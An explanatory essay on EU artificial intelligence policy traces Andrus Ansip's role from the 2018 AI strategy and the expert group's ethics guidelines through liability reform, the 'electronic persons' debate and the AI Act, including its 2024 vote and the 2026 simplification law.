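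Metzinger and others had also drafted a section on long-term risks, warning that AI systems might one day become so intelligent that they escaped human control, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger considered this very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore. The group cut the section down to a footnote recording that some members saw such risks and many others thought them unrealistic.

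Industry does not seem to have been the main obstacle here. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Smuha confirms that opinions on the subject often did not divide industry from its critics. The experts argued until the last hour of their last meeting about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved study, but the group could not agree on whether artificial general intelligence was one of them.

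### The risks Ansip named

On 18 June 2018, four days after the experts' appointment, Ansip chaired a meeting on the ethical and social challenges of AI with 12 representatives of humanist, secularist and masonic organisations. The Commission holds such a meeting every year because the EU treaties require it to keep up a dialogue with philosophical organisations as well as churches. The participants discussed privacy, dignity, consumer protection, discrimination, social inclusion and the future of work, according to WiredGov's *AI* (2018).

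Ansip's published statement on the meeting began with the benefits of AI, "from better healthcare to safer transport". The one danger he named was biased decisions, which he thought diversity and gender balance in AI would help avoid. He urged his guests to continue the discussion through the AI Alliance. In December he mentioned bias again, along with privacy.

He said less about jobs and safety. In his statement on the day of the strategy, reprinted in LINO's *Artificial intelligence*, he compared AI to the steam engine and electricity and mentioned "new challenges" but not jobs. This fits the optimism about employment he had shown the EESC a month earlier. In his statements, he presented safety as something AI would improve.

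In his five press statements on AI between March 2018 and April 2019, Ansip did not mention loss of human control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. Frans Timmermans, the Commission's first vice-president, said after the June meeting that "we need to be in control of this transformation", but he was talking about society's power to steer technological change in line with its values, not control over the machines themselves. Ansip also gave speeches and wrote a blog in these years, so he may have raised the subject there.

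## Binding rules: from the 2018 liability review to the AI Act

The strategy's third idea was to check whether Europe's laws on safety and liability still fitted the technology. The European Commission began with a staff paper, *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), rather than a proposed law. Published on the same day as the strategy, the paper worked through imaginary accidents and listed questions for a group of legal experts. It stated that it did not commit the Commission to anything.

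### Who pays when a machine causes harm

In most member states the general rule is fault-based liability. An injured person must prove that somebody caused the injury by acting wrongly, either on purpose or through carelessness. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault. National laws apply it to particular risks, such as keeping animals or running a nuclear power plant. The usual reasoning is that whoever creates a risk for their own benefit should pay when it leads to harm.

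Manufacturers have faced a form of strict liability throughout the EU since the Product Liability Directive of 1985. The victim need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. According to a European Commission report (2018), the directive covers all movable products and electricity, but damage to property counts only above €500.

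A supermarket robot that carries stock and learns faster routes as it works might turn a corner too tightly and break a customer's leg. She could sue the supermarket for fault, but its staff may have followed every instruction and installed every update. The Commission's officials thought that the owner of an advanced robot might then escape liability, as the owner of a well-maintained building can in some countries when part of it collapses. Yet a robot that learns may cause harm even when it is perfectly maintained, and it is hard to say what its owner should have done to prevent it.

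If she sues the manufacturer instead, it may matter where the faulty instruction came from. The directive defined products as movable items. It had worked well enough for software built into a machine, but it was unclear whether it applied to software that a customer obtains separately. If the robot relied on a map from an outside company, supplying that data might count as a service, which the directive did not cover.

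She must also show that the robot was defective. A product was defective if it lacked the safety that the average consumer was entitled to expect, taking into account when the manufacturer put it on the market. This robot may have been safe then and learned the dangerous shortcut months later. The manufacturer could also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

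An accident in the United States shows how hard it can be to find a defect. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under a lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. The car's driver-assistance system was steering and had not detected the lorry. According to the European Commission, the American investigators nevertheless concluded that no specific defect in the system had caused the crash. They found that the system had functioned as designed and that the driver had relied on it too much.

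Finally, the customer must prove what caused the accident. It could have been a broken sensor, a bad map, a hacker or the robot's own learning, and the evidence is in software she cannot inspect. If a hacker was responsible, she will probably never find out who it was.

These gaps matter less where the law already makes the operator of a machine strictly liable. If a delivery drone drops a parcel on somebody, most national laws on aircraft let the victim claim from the operator without explaining why the drone failed. Victims of car accidents can claim directly from an insurer, because EU law makes motor insurance compulsory. The insurer, which has more expertise than the victim, may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Commission officials raised the possibility of strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI devices, and of shifting the burden of proof, but did not choose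 between them. The European consumer organisation BEUC had wanted more concrete action, according to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*.

### Electronic persons and a vacuum cleaner

The European Parliament (2017) had already gone further in its resolution of 16 February 2017, which asked the Commission to propose a law on robotics and AI that would cover developments over the next 10 to 15 years. Parliament wanted the Commission to study compulsory insurance for some kinds of robots, backed by a fund for uninsured damage. It also suggested that a person's responsibility should grow with how much they had trained the robot.

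The last option on Parliament's list, which attracted the most attention, was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The idea resembles the legal personality of a company, which can owe money and appear in court without being human. If the supermarket's robot had this status and a fund of its own, the customer could claim from the fund without working out who had made the mistake.

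But someone would have to pay into the fund, and the manufacturer or owner might use the robot's legal status to limit their own liability. Compulsory insurance would pay the customer just as well without creating a new kind of legal person. Parliament itself stated that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

The European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017) records the debate on the eve of the vote, in which members disagreed over the idea. Mady Delvaux, the report's lead author, insisted that nobody wanted to treat robots as human beings. Dita Charanzová, who spoke for the internal market committee, called electronic persons "pure science fiction". Kaja Kallas, from Ansip's own Estonian Reform Party, objected to both electronic personality and strict liability because she thought people would not become active, responsible users if the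 law shifted all responsibility to robots or their makers. In April 2018, shortly before the strategy came out, a group of experts in AI, robotics and law published an open letter against the proposal.

At the press conference on the strategy, a journalist asked Ansip whether robots would take over in Brussels and have human rights. He replied that one of his robots, a vacuum cleaner, was cleaning his apartment at that moment, and that he did not think it "has to get human rights", as Embling reported in *I won't be replaced by robot vacuum cleaner, quips EU commissioner*. He also doubted it would do his job better than he did. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the commissioner for industry, said that robots would never be treated as humans.

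Ansip's joke was a fair answer to the question, but Parliament had proposed a way to pay for damage, not human rights for machines. A vacuum cleaner can cause damage without having rights, for instance by tripping a visitor. His reply does not show whether he had a view on who should pay in such a case.

### What became of the liability review

The European Commission's experts on liability and new technologies compared existing national laws and saw no need to give machines legal personality. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Product liability update* summarises their 2019 report. The Commission then published the report on safety and liability that the 2018 strategy had promised, and in September 2022 it proposed two directives.

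The EU adopted one of them, a new Product Liability Directive, in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will apply to products that come onto the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim has shown that this is likely. The supermarket customer would therefore have a much better chance against the manufacturer.

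The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims with fault-based claims by giving them access to evidence and, in some cases, presuming that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on national laws, which differ between countries. Ansip had complained about such differences in other areas.

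### Whether to pass a law on AI

Liability law mostly applies after somebody has been harmed, whereas a law on AI itself could impose duties beforehand. Ansip's view of such a law while he was a commissioner is harder to establish. In his November 2016 article, he wrote that regulation had to guarantee privacy, safety and data protection but must not be "so heavy-handed as to stifle innovation". He also wanted laws flexible enough to keep up with digital technology. He was setting conditions for regulation rather than opposing it, and he did not say in the article that a law on AI would be premature.

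The Commission as a whole chose to wait. Petitjean reports in *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs* that Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, told Parliament's industry committee on 16 May 2018 that his department planned no AI legislation before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019. As coordinating vice-president, Ansip shared responsibility for that choice, but Viola's words are not evidence of Ansip's personal opinion.

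In the 2017 debate on robots, Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, had explained why the Commission was waiting. He told Parliament that existing EU laws on machinery, product safety and personal data already applied to robots. The Commission was also reviewing its liability rules, and it wanted to learn from tests and consult widely before deciding whether new laws were necessary. Michał Boni, a Polish member, agreed that it was "not the time for strong regulation" and preferred a code of conduct.

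Delvaux thought that legislators should regulate where necessary, "sans excès" (without excess), and start while the technology was still developing. The Greens/EFA group made the same demand in the title of *EU Commission must create a legal framework* (2017). After the Ethics Guidelines came out in 2019, one critic told Axios (*An international push for AI ethics*, 2019) that developers had no incentive to follow them, since building in ethics would slow their systems down and perhaps make them less capable. The critic also feared that a company facing several competing sets of guidelines might follow none.

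Waiting was reasonable for liability, since in 2018 there were hardly any court decisions on accidents with autonomous machines. The case for waiting was weaker for citizen scoring and police facial recognition, because legislators could object to the uses themselves without waiting for accidents. A law drafted in 2018 would probably have needed early revision, because general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT became important only later. But the EU takes years to make a law, so waiting delayed binding rules even further.

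Ursula von der Leyen became Commission president in December 2019. She had pledged to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI: The Brave New World*. The Commission published a consultation paper within that time and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By then, Ansip had been in the European Parliament for almost two years.

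### Ansip's work on AI in Parliament

Ansip sat on Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) from September 2020 to March 2022. As the Renew group's shadow rapporteur on the committee's final report, he negotiated the text for his group with the lead author, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss. The members called for risk-based AI rules, suitable liability law, more help for small firms, and "sandboxes" in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. They also wanted an EU cyber defence agency.

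Parliament adopted the report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The resulting resolution had no legal force and came a year after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it could influence the negotiations on the Act but did not start them.

When the committee adopted its text, Ansip called it "a good vision paper", according to Renew Europe. On the day of the plenary vote, he said that the EU "must significantly increase its investments in AI" to have competitive solutions, as quoted in Renew Europe's *European Parliament endorses Roadmap to make the EU an Artificial Intelligence leader*. He wanted AI to serve people and respect their privacy, and he praised the report for encouraging greater use of the technology. Apart from the point about privacy, his remarks were close to what he had said about investment in April 2018.

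Ansip did not mention the AI Act in either statement, but two of his colleagues did in the same press releases. Svenja Hahn, a German member who coordinated Renew's work in the committee, said that the Act had to support start-ups and innovation while guaranteeing civil rights. Dragoș Tudorache, who chaired the committee and was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, wanted closer cooperation with democratic partners on digital rules. Ansip may well have agreed with both.

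From October 2020 until he left Parliament in July 2024, he was also a vice-chair of the internal market committee, which shared the lead on the Act with the civil liberties committee. A vice-chair can stand in for the chair at meetings but has no special power over the text. That power lay mainly with Tudorache and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and with the shadow rapporteurs, including Hahn for Renew.

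Ansip himself led the committee's work on other subjects. According to the European Parliament, he wrote the committee's 2022 opinion on a European digital identity, a system that lets people prove who they are online. The subject was familiar to him as a former prime minister of Estonia. He also represented Renew in work on the committee's opinions about the EU's data strategy and semiconductor industry, which affect the data and computing power available to AI developers.

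### The AI Act and the vote of March 2024

The AI Act bans a few of the riskiest practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and manipulating people in ways likely to cause serious harm. It allows high-risk uses under conditions. For example, the developer of a system that ranks job applicants must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. A chatbot's developer must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds no new duties for an ordinary spam filter. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

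Several of these rules revive "red lines" that the expert group had dropped from its guidelines in 2019, including the ban on scoring citizens and the requirement to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act also restricts police use of facial recognition. But it does not cover military AI, so it does not restrict research on autonomous weapons, another of Metzinger's red lines.

Parliament and the Council also added duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. Recital 110 lists among those risks a possible loss of control over models that do not act as people intend. The expert group had confined such long-term concerns to a footnote.

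In June 2023 Parliament approved its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to paninfo.lt's *EP pasirengęs derėtis dėl pirmųjų dirbtinio intelekto taisyklių*. Parliament reached agreement with the member states that December and approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists Ansip among those who voted for the Act. Hahn abstained, although she had negotiated the text for Renew. Yana Toom, another Estonian in the group, also abstained. The other six Estonian members all voted in favour. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records 80 Renew members in favour, two against and seven abstaining. Six of those who abstained were German.

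Ansip voted with nine-tenths of his group and most Estonian members, so his vote is weak evidence of his view of particular provisions. It does show that he was willing to support binding rules on AI. The vote is also consistent with his old complaint about national fragmentation, since the Act is a regulation rather than a directive, but he may have had other reasons.

### The Act after the 2026 simplification law

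The Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026.

Before they could, the European Commission proposed to simplify the Act (*Euroopa Parlamendi ja nõukogu määrus*, 2025). It argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Ansip had left Parliament more than a year earlier. His former committee dealt with the proposal together with the civil liberties committee, and by February 2026 members had tabled well over a hundred amendments (European Parliament, *Muudatusettepanekud 25–170*, 2026).

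The simplification law of 2026 kept the division of AI by risk but gave companies more time to meet the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed that these duties start by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. On that timetable, job applicants would get the Act's full protection against unfair ranking systems more than nine years after the 2018 strategy.
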